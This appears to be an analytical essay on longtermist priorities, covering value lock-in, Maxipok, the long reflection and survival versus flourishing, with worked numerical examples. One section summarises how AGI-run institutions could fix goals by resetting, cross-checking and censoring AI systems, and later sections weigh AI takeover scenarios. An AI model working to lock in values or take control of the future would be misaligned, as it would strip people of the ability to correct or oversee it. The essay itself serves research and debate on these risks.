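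Measures like these protect against particular dangers, and somebody may discover one that none of them covers. They could still compare well with a world government. If they halved the 1% risk in every century and sacrificed nothing else of value, the future would be worth 199v, about a fifth of the 949v from a world government that never failed. But a government that lowers the value of every century by 5% would do better than 199v only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny stayed below about 4% per thousand years. Caplan's estimate for a united world is 25%, though that includes regimes that eventually end.

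## Does locking in values make the future safer but worse?

Past totalitarian regimes changed or fell because leaders died, foreign armies invaded or officials stopped believing in the system. A civilization that removed all these causes of change could keep the same values indefinitely. It might be very safe, because nobody would be fighting over who should rule or what society is for. But it would also keep any moral mistakes it made before its values were fixed.

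### What has to stay the same, and for how long

In *The Precipice*, Ord describes lock-in as making key aspects of a civilization's future almost impossible to change. This description doesn't specify for whom. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that powerful people might be able to change their society but never want to. Its values would then last just as long as if change were impossible.

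Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) instead counts a feature of the future as locked in if its long-run form was very uncertain before a certain time, but far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. By this definition, even human extinction is a lock-in. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a small part of the original range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. It doesn't have to last forever, and Finnveden and colleagues would count one that ended after a billion years, when the civilization met aliens. Riedel's earlier, narrower definition, which *What is lock-in* describes, requires a single decision-maker at the top of the world order whose values never change.

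Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze people's first guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and is still willing to listen. The two could be equally stable, and perhaps equally safe, but could lead to futures that differ enormously in value.

Anyone who predicts that values will last also has to explain what will stop them from changing. The table lists the main causes of change that MacAskill and Finnveden et al. discuss.

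| Cause of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Spain and its local allies conquered the Aztec Empire after about a century | A world government, or defences that no attacker can overcome |
| Death | Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass a few years after Mary I had made everyone attend it | Rulers who don't age, or AI systems that carry out their wishes |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A point at which nothing important is left to invent |
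| Rebellion | Soldiers stage a coup, or decline to stop one | Automated armies and police |
| Changes of mind | People hear a new argument and accept it | Minds that somebody has designed or altered to keep their values |

### How AI could keep a goal fixed

Founders have never had much control over how later generations interpret their wishes. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would remove this limit. An institution could store an artificial mind that understood its founders' goals and start a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling.

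Digital storage could protect that mind from damage almost perfectly. The institution could keep several copies and regularly correct each binary digit to match the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting a digit wrong between corrections, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million times. This assumes that errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that no single meteor or earthquake could destroy them together.

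The institution must also stay motivated to pursue the stored goal. Human officials have other aims, such as status and survival, but AGI systems could do all the work, including policing and defence. This assumes developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody knew how to do reliably when Finnveden and colleagues wrote. But Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face a relatively easy version of the problem. It wouldn't need AI more capable than people, and its systems could be slow and expensive, because it could ban competing ones.

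Even a loyal AI system might change its values as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier state, or have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. It could describe a hard case to many copies in different ways and compare their answers. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it, or even halt all philosophy.

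Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with overwhelming military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up. It could then spread copies of everything it needed across the Earth and watch anyone capable of building a rival.

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and survival are solid, but are less sure that an institution could rule out every change in its AI systems' values. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely if it had to. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

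These claims are about what is feasible, and people might not choose to do it. But they might have selfish reasons to start. If AGI greatly sped up social and technological change, human leaders might need unusually stable institutions just to stay in power, or even alive, for the rest of their natural lifespans. Once they had built those institutions, making them last far longer might take little extra effort.

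### What history shows about persistence

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may eventually set. His main example is ancient China, where many philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought. Confucianism was relatively obscure at first, but according to *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*, it became influential under the Han dynasty and remained so for over a thousand years. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a similar period of competition between moral views, and that advanced AI could end it.

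In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) notes that the Hundred Schools period is also called the Warring States period. Many ideas could flourish because no empire controlled China, so he would look to political institutions, more than technology, to explain why values become fixed. He adds that writing helped ideas last but also greatly increased their number. He thinks MacAskill offers no measure of how easily societies change and little evidence that ours is unusually changeable.

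History shows more clearly that people try to fix values than that they succeed. MacAskill describes how Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and how Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million. The Cathars had disappeared across Europe by 1350. But destroying one set of beliefs is easier than preserving another. Mary I's religious policy, for example, barely outlived her.

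Even so, brief control could grow into permanent control. In Persistent Path-Dependence, MacAskill imagines a world government that can count on ten years in power and uses them to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the chance of losing power is 20% in the first term and halves with every term, the government has about a 65% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 20% per term, it has only an 11% chance of getting through ten terms, or about 10,000 years.

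### Could anything short of extinction last?

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that Maxipok would not be justified even if, as some people think, the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. If they did fade, that would justify the narrower rule of maximizing the chance that some civilization descended from ours survives. Preventing an AI takeover would not raise that chance, because the AI systems would probably build a lasting civilization of their own.

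Extinction may also destroy less value than it seems, because another civilization could replace ours. MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, some other species would probably build a civilization. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If each chance is 50%, there is a 25% chance that the region would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as us on average, preventing extinction would then be worth about 75% less than if nobody replaced us.

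MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. They emphasize space settlement as well as AGI. Star systems may be very easy to defend, because attackers have to cross enormous distances and defenders could shield themselves with clouds of dust. Whoever claimed a system first could keep it indefinitely. Many sets of values could become fixed this way, each in its own territory, without a world government.

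Robin Hanson is sceptical of the argument from AGI. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that cities, firms and nations are roughly immortal but often change their values, and that software can be copied forever but decays as the world around it changes. He thinks one power could impose its values everywhere only if a single AI system improved itself extremely quickly, which he doubts will happen. Even then, he expects aliens to compete with it in about a billion years.

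Finnveden and colleagues describe ways to prevent the drift that Hanson observes, such as resetting AI systems, something no city or firm could do to its people. But nobody has tested these methods for even a century. Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his case that this may be the most important century in history. He wrote in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

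Schliesser objects that if the argument requires most of the great powers to agree on one institution, it requires something close to world peace, which he considers utopian. MacAskill thinks one country could come to dominate instead, or several could use AGI to enforce treaties between them. But a country that locked in its own values without dominating the world would still have to survive threats from its neighbours.

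### Why long-lived futures might be mostly locked in

If lock-in works, it could remove several causes of catastrophe. Rulers who never die leave no succession to fight over. States that trust an enforced treaty don't have to race to build weapons. A society whose values can't drift will not produce a generation that wants to destroy it.

Suppose half of all civilizations lock in their values and face a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per century, while the other half stay open and face a 1% risk. After 100 centuries, about 71% of the survivors are locked in, and after 500 centuries, about 99% are. On average, a locked-in civilization completes 999 centuries and an open one completes 99. Locked-in civilizations therefore account for most of the expected value of the future, unless each of their centuries is worth less than about a tenth of an open one. The total expected value depends heavily on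 how good the locked-in values are.

Most long-lived civilizations could be locked in even if lock-in didn't make them safer. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Suppose open and locked-in civilizations face the same risk of catastrophe, and 2% of the open survivors become locked in each century. After 100 centuries, 87% of the survivors will be locked in. Someone who looked only at those survivors might wrongly conclude that lock-in had made them safer.

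The chance of lock-in might also fall over time. If it started at 2% per century and halved every century, about 96% of the survivors would stay open forever. But it would fall that far only if something kept preventing would-be rulers from taking permanent control. As Finnveden and colleagues note, a society that makes lock-in permanently unlikely has already stabilized at least part of itself.

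### Does fixing values really reduce risk?

A civilization with very stable values can still respond badly to new dangers, and its precautions against value drift could make its response worse. If an institution refuses to study unfamiliar ideas or improve its AI systems, it may not recognize a new threat, or may lack the tools to stop it. If it stops technological development too early, the civilization might never leave Earth, where the ageing Sun will probably make complex life impossible within one to two billion years. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about computer security, because hackers might be able to do worldwide damage in a centralized world but not in a divided one.

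Suppose this rigidity raises the risk in the locked-in worlds from 0.1% to 0.5% per century. The expected number of centuries each completes then falls from 999 to 199. That is still twice as many as in the open worlds, but the locked-in half now accounts for only two-thirds of the expected centuries, down from nine-tenths.

An institution could also survive without the people it was meant to serve. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilization would be safe from biological pandemics and could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the Sun. Humans might die in either disaster. If the institution kept following its constitution but produced almost nothing of value, its survival would not be evidence that humans were safe.

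Safety may not require fixed values either. An institution could resist every source of change except those its members accept, such as votes or moral arguments. If weapons and war cause most of the danger, a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction might make a world with such institutions nearly as safe as one with a single fixed ideology. But MacAskill warns that a few minimal shared rules could gradually lead to a much more complete lock-in.

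### Good values, bad values and room for revision

The people most likely to lock in their values may have particularly bad ones. MacAskill expects narcissism and sadism to be unusually common among those who seek absolute power. In the past, new generations grew up with views of their own, but future rulers might be able to create citizens who sincerely agree with them, in which case the regime would need no secret police and nobody inside it would want to change it.

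Good values would last just as well as bad ones if people locked them in, but people who lock in bad values usually think those values are good. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would look back on the result as moral progress. He concluded that we should not lock in present Western values, since we are probably still far from the moral truth.

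Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's values are good enough to produce a future worth 100, and that otherwise they produce one worth 10. Locking them in now has an expected value of 19. Society could instead fix only a procedure for revising values, such as free debate and regular elections. If this has a 50% chance of leading to the better future, and otherwise leads to the worse one, its expected value is 55. Somebody might exploit the procedure to seize power and impose worthless values forever, but it would still be the better choice unless the chance of this exceeded about 65%.

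The choice is different for someone who is 60% sure that today's values are good enough. On that view, locking them in is worth 64, more than the procedure is worth even with no risk of a takeover. But such confidence is a poor guide, because people on the other side of any moral dispute may be just as sure.

*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill recommends open-minded and exploratory values if lock-in is coming anyway, but says that removing the risk of lock-in would be better still. He also describes a "lock-in paradox": society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Free speech, for example, would need protection from any majority that wanted to abolish it for good.

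### The long reflection

Ord proposes that humanity make itself safe before deciding what to do with the future. *What is existential security* quotes passages from *The Precipice* in which he describes three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It then spends a long period, which he calls the long reflection, working out what is valuable. It sets out to achieve its potential only after that.

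The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), suggests that a long reflection might come before any irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars. Ord suggests that the reflection could take centuries or more, and MacAskill once said perhaps a million years.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects that practically irreversible change is normal. Many small choices about technology, work and family add up within a few decades to changes that are too expensive to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a far more powerful and intrusive authority than preventing only nuclear wars or pandemics. People would grow used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong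 it, perhaps forever. Hanson later made a similar point about MacAskill's proposals. He expects values to converge faster if central powers regulate competition than if nobody does.

One reply is that the reflection wouldn't have to prevent ordinary change. People could keep inventing, trading and moving house, as long as they stayed free to argue about their direction and avoided the few irreversible decisions. This would require much less control. But it may be hard to tell which decisions are irreversible before anyone makes them.

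It may also be impossible to complete the first phase without beginning the third. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Long reflection* records the objection that measures to reduce risk often rule out moral options. For instance, a world government that made humanity safe would already have settled much of what the reflection was supposed to decide.

The benefits of reflection are uncertain too, because it might not lead people to agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people who think about morality to walkers who start in the same place but could end up further apart the longer they walk. But reflection could help each group correct its own mistakes.

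### How long is it worth waiting?

Delaying lock-in gives people more time to improve their values, but may also expose them to danger for longer. Suppose that lock-in would end all existential risk, and that the future would be worth 20 if people locked in today's values. Perfect reflection would raise this to 60, and each decade of reflection closes 5% of the remaining gap. The first decade raises the value from 20 to 22, so waiting that decade is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe during it is below about 9%, because 22 × 0.91 is roughly 20. Later decades bring smaller improvements, so people should eventually stop waiting even if the risk is low.

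| Risk per decade before lock-in | Best time to wait | Chance of surviving the wait | Value of the future if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 690 years | 93% | 58.8 | 54.9 |
| 1% | 270 years | 76% | 50.0 | 38.1 |
| 5% | 60 years | 74% | 30.6 | 22.5 |
| 10% | No wait | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% per decade, people should accept a total risk of nearly one in four in return for much better values. If it is 10% per decade, they should lock in today's values at once, however poor those values are. If reflection closed only 1% of the gap per decade, waiting even one decade would be worthwhile only if the risk in that decade were below about 2%.

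The example may overstate the urgency of lock-in, because it assumes that lock-in ends all risk. If locked-in worlds still faced some danger, only the *extra* risk of staying open would count against waiting. On the other hand, a tyrant might impose worthless values during the wait. A 1% chance of this per decade would count against delay in the same way as a 1% chance of extinction.

The figures support Ord's order of priorities, as long as people can reduce risk without fixing their values. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% per decade raises the expected value from 38.1 to 54.9, partly because it makes a longer reflection worthwhile. But suppose, as Hanson fears, that only a powerful central authority could cut the risk this much, and that it might immediately freeze today's values, leaving a future worth 20. Creating the authority would then be a mistake if the chance of a freeze were above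 about 48%. If the authority might impose worthless values instead, the threshold would be about 31%.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a society could make itself stable before settling on its values, and commit to particular values only as it became more confident of them over hundreds of years. For example, it might permanently ban certain weapons early on and leave most moral questions open. MacAskill and Assadi propose a temporary ban on claiming or settling territory in space, so that the first powers to get there don't decide who owns it forever. But the longer that ban lasts, the longer a single disaster could reach everyone.

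## How should the correlation affect which work to prioritize?

A ban on settling space could give people time to choose better values, but it would also leave everyone vulnerable to a single disaster for longer. Anyone who strictly followed Bostrom's Maxipok rule would reject the ban if it raised existential risk at all, however much it improved the future. Bostrom offers Maxipok only as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially. It appeals to them because they need to estimate only the probability of avoiding catastrophe, not how good every possible future would be. The stakes also seem high enough to outweigh most other aims. Trammell quotes Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

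Maxipok ranks actions correctly if the worlds each action saves have the same average value and none of the actions does much to change the value of surviving worlds. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes a similar condition from Bostrom, who wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If surviving futures are all about equally good, as Dichotomy implies, it hardly matters which of them we save.

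Three imaginary projects show how the rule can fail. As before, well-run and badly run worlds are equally likely. Well-run worlds have a 2% risk of catastrophe and futures worth 19% of the best feasible one, while badly run worlds have a 38% risk and futures worth 1%.

| Project | Rise in overall survival | Gain, as a share of the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons inspections that cut risk by 2 points, in badly run worlds only | 1 point | 0.01% |
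| A warning system that cuts risk by 0.5 points, in well-run worlds only | 0.25 points | 0.048% |
| A better constitution that raises the value of every surviving future by 0.1 points | None | 0.08% |

Maxipok ranks the inspections first and the constitution last, the reverse of the correct order. It undervalues the warning system because it leaves out that the worlds this system saves are better, and it leaves out the constitution's benefit to worlds that would have survived anyway. In the world government example, following maxipok does more harm than good.

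Examples like these don't show whether Maxipok is a good rule of thumb, because a rule of thumb only has to work better in practice than the alternatives. Maxipok also has a political advantage, since rival governments can agree that nobody should destroy the world without agreeing on what to do with it. MacAskill and Assadi think altruists should look more widely for "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. All three projects in the table meet that standard, so it can help people find promising projects but not choose between them.

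### Comparing survival with flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell compare work on survival with work on flourishing, using a survival probability, S, of 80% and an average value of surviving futures, F, of 10%. Raising F by one percentage point adds 0.8% of the value of the best feasible future, while raising S by one point adds 0.1%. A one-point increase in F is therefore worth 8 times as much as a one-point increase in S.

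They prefer to compare equal proportional reductions in the two shortfalls. S is 20 points below its maximum and F is 90 points below. Closing 1% of each gap raises S by 0.2 points, which is worth 0.02%, and F by 0.9 points, which is worth 0.72%. By this measure, flourishing matters 36 times as much as survival.

Both ratios depend heavily on how hard it is to flourish. Within the range that MacAskill and Trammell find reasonable, the proportional ratio runs from 1.9 (if S is 65% and F is 50%) to about 9,800 (if S is 99% and F is 1%). MacAskill and Trammell settle on around 100. But if F were 90% and S were still 80%, closing 1% of the gap in survival would be worth more than twice as much as closing 1% of the gap in flourishing.

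*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written debate on this choice. MacAskill suggested that if value has an upper limit, as common sense holds, a wonderful society confined to our solar system might already be more than halfway to it. F could then be high. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, expects a civilization that spreads through space to achieve only 0.0001% of the possible value. On his figures, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of using 1% of the universe in the best way would be worth 100 times as much as avoiding extinction. He still spends more of his resources on preventing extinction, partly because he would prefer not to die in his thirties.

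The ratios also depend on what counts as survival. Moorhouse said in Tremlett's debate that the extinction of *all* intelligent life from Earth, including AI systems, is much less than 1% likely this century. On that definition, S is above 99% and preventing an AI takeover counts as work on flourishing, so a large ratio in favour of flourishing would be no reason to stop that work. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this ambiguity by counting a takeover that leaves a nearly worthless future as a failure to survive.

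Preventing extinction isn't necessarily the priority even when survival is very unlikely. John imagines a 90% chance of extinction and a best future 1,000 times as good as the ordinary surviving one. Eliminating the risk would multiply the expected value of the future by 10. Guaranteeing the best future if humanity survives would multiply it by 1,000, although John puts this figure at 100. Greg Colbourn replied that if extinction is both likely and near, work on flourishing won't have time to have an effect.

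Discounting the value of rescued worlds would increase the advantage of work on flourishing over work on survival. If an average rescued future is worth 1.9% instead of 10%, a point of survival adds only 0.019%, and a point of flourishing is worth about 42 times as much, up from 8. The proportional ratio rises from 36 to about 189. But these figures apply only to efforts that prevent the same share of catastrophes in well-run worlds as in others. The per-point ratio stays at 8 for an effort that cuts risk by the same number of points everywhere, and falls to about 4 for one that works only in well-run worlds.

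Work on flourishing also does more good in some worlds than in others, because improvements are wasted if a catastrophe follows. In the example, a well-run world is only 1.6 times as likely to survive as a badly run one, but its future is worth 19 times as much. Which worlds an effort improves therefore matters much less than which worlds it saves.

### Neglectedness and tractability

The ratios so far measure how much value is at stake. The value of extra work also depends on how many people already work on the problem and how much progress the extra work would make. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences roughly cancel out.

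If each guess could fall anywhere in its range, their combined effect could favor either flourishing or survival by up to a factor of ten. With a scale ratio of 36, work on flourishing would still be at least 3.6 times as valuable as work on survival. With a ratio of 1.9, work on survival could be about five times as valuable as work on flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that work on flourishing is at least comparable in value, and they expect personal skills to determine the better choice for many people.

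They think flourishing will remain neglected because hardly anyone has a personal stake in it. Most people want to avoid dying, and the value that American officials put on a life implies that the country should pay over $1 trillion to eliminate a 0.1% risk of everyone in it being killed. But few people care how other galaxies are eventually used. In the debate, Tremlett objected that officials use the value of a life to choose between ordinary investments, so it may be a poor guide to what a country would pay to prevent extinction.

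John added that many attempts to change the long-run future are attempts to gain power for people with certain values. Many people compete for power, so these attempts may face strong opposition. He suggested that the most neglected opportunities are changes that would shift power only in the distant future, since few people are competing for power that far ahead.

The demand for safety also makes survival work more tractable, because a campaigner may only have to show people that a danger is real. Someone who wants legal rights for AI systems may have to persuade people to act against their own interests. One company can stockpile protective equipment, but rules about who owns other star systems probably need an international agreement.

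MacAskill is encouraged by the history of work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics. A decade before the debate, he doubted that anyone could do much about either, but early research and new organizations created many useful projects. This shows that a field can become tractable, but it is weak evidence that work on flourishing will, because we hear less about fields in which early work led nowhere.

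### When the outcome may already be settled

Suppose a law has a 50% chance of passing a city council. Lobbying the members could easily change the result if they are undecided, but probably won't if they will all follow the mayor, who has already decided but hasn't told anyone. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* asks whether the future is more like the second case. Moorhouse wrote the text and Carlo Leonardo Attubato devised the formal model, in which flourishing means reaching a mostly great future if humanity survives.

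Let p be the true probability of success. In the model, a unit of effort raises the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a fixed amount α. When α is small, this raises p by about α × p(1 − p). The increase is largest when p is 50% and about 25 times smaller when p is 1% or 99%.

If we are unsure of p, the expected effect is α multiplied by

E[p(1 − p)] = p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p),

where p̄ is the average of the possible values of p and Var(p) is their variance. The formula follows from the fact that E[p²] equals p̄² + Var(p). Uncertainty about p therefore always lowers the expected effect. If p is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, for example, the average is 50% but the variance is 0.2025, so effort achieves 81% less than it would if p were known to be 50%. If success is either certain or impossible, effort achieves nothing.

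Moorhouse and Attubato think the true chance of flourishing is most likely close to zero, but they give some weight to middling values and a little to values near one. This uncertainty lowers the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. They expect a smaller reduction for work on survival because we know more about it. Nuclear near-misses suggest that survival isn't guaranteed, and humanity's record so far shows that it can survive at its present level of technology. After adjusting for uncertainty in both, survival work looks about twice as promising relative to flourishing work as it did before, which implies a reduction of roughly 20% for survival.

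The well-run and badly run worlds happen to give the same penalty. Their survival probabilities are 98% and 62%, so the variance is 0.0324, which is about 20% of 0.8 × 0.2. In the model, the effort would mostly save badly run worlds, because a small shift in log-odds raises survival by 12 times as many percentage points in a badly run world as in a well-run one. The average rescued future is therefore worth about 2.4% of the best, a roughly fourfold discount.

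We can combine these corrections if we treat F as a probability and assume that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of survival or flourishing by the same amount, α. The effort is worth α × S × F(1 − F) if spent on flourishing and α × F × S(1 − S) if spent on survival. Flourishing work is therefore worth (1 − F)/(1 − S) times as much as survival work, or 4.5 times when S is 80% and F is 10%. Moorhouse and Attubato's correction for uncertainty about whether flourishing is already settled halves this to about 2.3, and the fourfold discount for rescued worlds then raises it to about 9, so the discount matters more in this example.

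Much depends on the assumption that effort shifts both log-odds equally. Moorhouse and Attubato acknowledge that α varies enormously between problems, and the formula fails if α depends on p. They also find the penalties strikingly small. The Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent near-total ignorance about a probability, puts extra weight near zero and one, yet even it only halves the expected effect. That is a modest correction when reasonable estimates of the scale ratio differ by a factor of thousands.

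### Acting as if the other factor will go well

When the value of the future is the product of survival and flourishing, work on one does the most good in worlds where the other is high. Moorhouse and Attubato therefore recommend that people who work on survival plan as if surviving futures will be good, and that people who work on flourishing plan as if humanity will survive. They needn't believe that things will go well, since the recommendation is only about which possibilities should count most in their plans.

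This is why the warning system in the table does more good than the weapons inspections, even though it prevents only a quarter as many catastrophes. The inspections cut risk by 2 points in the half of worlds where F is 1%, for a gain of 0.5 × 2% × 1%, or 0.01%. The warning system cuts risk by only 0.5 points, but it does so in the half where F is 19%, for a gain of 0.5 × 0.5% × 19%, or 0.0475%, which is nearly five times as much.

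The rule doesn't justify ignoring badly run worlds, because they have much more risk to remove. Eliminating all the risk in badly run worlds would be worth 0.19% of the best feasible future, the same as eliminating all the risk in well-run ones. The warning system could also easily be the harder project, because it has to remove a quarter of a well-run world's risk, while the inspections remove only about a nineteenth of a badly run world's.

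For work on flourishing, the rule means planning for the worlds where humanity survives, even if they are unusual. Suppose someone thinks humanity will survive only if governments cooperate to slow down AI development. A proposal for sharing territory in space should then suit cooperative governments, even if such cooperation is unlikely, because a proposal designed for reckless rivals would be useful mainly in worlds where humanity does not survive for long.

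### Asteroids, war, pandemics and AI takeover

Asteroids are as likely to strike a world with a good future as one with a bad future, so the value of asteroid defence needs no discount for the correlation. But if natural causes have at most a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, they contribute at most about 0.01 percentage points of risk per century. Eliminating all of that risk would be worth about 0.001% of the best feasible future if the average rescued future is worth 10% of the best. Removing one percentage point of war risk would be worth more than 15 times as much, even if the rescued futures were worth only 1.9% of the best. Asteroid defence could still be the better investment if it were cheap enough.

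The case for a discount is stronger for work against war, especially work that restrains leaders who want to attack, but weaker for work that prevents false alarms or resolves underlying quarrels. One commenter on Trammell's post guessed that careful analysis would shift attention from nuclear war towards AI. The commenter also recalled a related idea from the researcher Seth Baum that, if civilization recovers quickly from a collapse, it may be better for a violent civilization to destroy itself before it develops weapons that could kill everyone.

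What we can learn about a world from an engineered pandemic depends on who would have caused it. Another commenter cited Pinker's observation that individual terrorism is easy but rare. One person could force a $100 million drug recall by planting poison in a pharmacy, yet hardly anyone tries. If malice is so rare, the greater danger may come from governments and companies with bad incentives. A third commenter replied that new technology is reducing the skill an attacker needs, so the past may be a poor guide. We can also infer little about the other eight billion people from a lone attacker. A world saved from such an attacker may have weak laboratory controls without being especially cruel or violent, so I expect a smaller discount on the value of its future than for a world saved from a deliberate war.

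If a pandemic wiped out humanity, another intelligent species might eventually replace us, which would make preventing pandemics less valuable. MacAskill and Trammell think such a replacement is more likely than not, but Mogensen was more doubtful in Tremlett's debate. He thinks evolution may be very unlikely to produce a technological culture twice, in which case an engineered pandemic might be the main way Earth could permanently lose intelligent life.

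An AI takeover would probably prevent another civilization from replacing humanity. MacAskill and Trammell point out that AI systems could fill space with worthless structures and displace aliens who would have used it well. That would be worse than an empty Earth. But the AI systems' future might have some value. MacAskill put the chance that many of them would be conscious at 80% or more, while Colbourn expected a single system with no consciousness. If a future run by AI were worth 4% of the best possible future and one run by people were worth 10%, preventing the takeover would gain 6% of the best future's value, instead of the 10% it would gain if the AI-run future were worthless.

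The worlds that face a takeover may be worse run than average but have greater potential, so the direction of the discount is unclear. The commenter who favoured a shift towards AI also suggested putting less emphasis on methods that might produce "almost aligned" systems, whose goals are close to ours but not close enough. Such methods could make survival more likely but add mostly bad futures.

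### Are these correlations too uncertain to guide action?

The same commenter doubted that anyone should spend more than a few days on the subject. Further study would soon run into questions that nobody knows how to answer, such as whether a society recovering from a biological attack would be better or worse placed to build a great future. Gloor similarly worried that Trammell's reasoning might not lead to useful conclusions.

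Uncertainty about the direction of a correlation weakens the case for a discount. Suppose we can't tell whether an effort cuts risk by the same proportion in both kinds of world, by the same number of percentage points in both, or only in well-run worlds. The average rescued future would be worth 1.9% in the first case, 10% in the second and 19% in the third. If a percentage point of overall survival is equally likely to come from each case, its expected value is about 10.3% of a point, almost the same as with no correlation.

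A discount can also change a decision only if the options are otherwise close in cost-effectiveness. If one project prevents fifty times as much risk per dollar as another, a fivefold discount won't reverse their order, but it could if the factor were three. The exception is a project that would save a future worse than nothing, which isn't worthwhile however cost-effective it is at preventing risk.

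Many projects look good whether the priority is survival or flourishing. A participant in Tremlett's debate who posts as OscarD found it surprisingly hard to name work whose importance depends on that choice. Helping governments understand advanced AI, for instance, could both prevent a catastrophe and improve the future after it. The choice matters more for specialized work. Research on controlling AI systems looks better if extinction is the main concern, while research on the welfare of digital minds looks better if flourishing is.

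### Does survival keep our options open?

Someone unsure about all of this might still put survival first, because extinction is permanent and survivors can improve their society later. Mogensen made a similar point in the debate, contrasting extinction with better values and institutions, which may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. If bad values become permanent first, survivors won't be able to improve them later.

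Another version of the argument is meant for people who fear that the future may be worse than nothing. On this version, we should keep civilization going for now, since wiser descendants could always decide to end it or to stay out of space. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a 2023 forum post, objects that the inhabitants of a terrible world are the least likely to make that decision. They would need to reflect carefully, care about everyone affected and act together, and a world where people did all that would probably not be terrible.

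Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth −150, so its expected value is zero. If every bad world stopped itself in time, survival would be worth 60. If only one bad world in ten did, it would be worth 6. Multiplying the value of stopping a bad future by the average world's chance of stopping would greatly overstate the value of having the option to stop, because the worlds most able to stop are the ones that least need to.

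Distance could make stopping harder still. The post quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that if people settle space before they have reflected together, their civilizations may be too far apart to coordinate. Careful reflection might not help either, because one commenter worries that people could reflect at length and still endorse cruel punishments or accept enormous suffering for the sake of other goals. Keeping humanity's options open is useful to a person only if humanity would choose roughly as that person would.

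Gloor, whom the post also quotes, thinks the argument still makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, but not overwhelmingly so. Even a thoughtful civilization would have some suffering to prevent, and its people would know more than we do about how to prevent it. They might also discover reasons to change which futures we should fear. But these benefits arise mostly in worlds where thoughtful people are in control, so anyone who wants to preserve the option also has a reason to make such worlds more likely.
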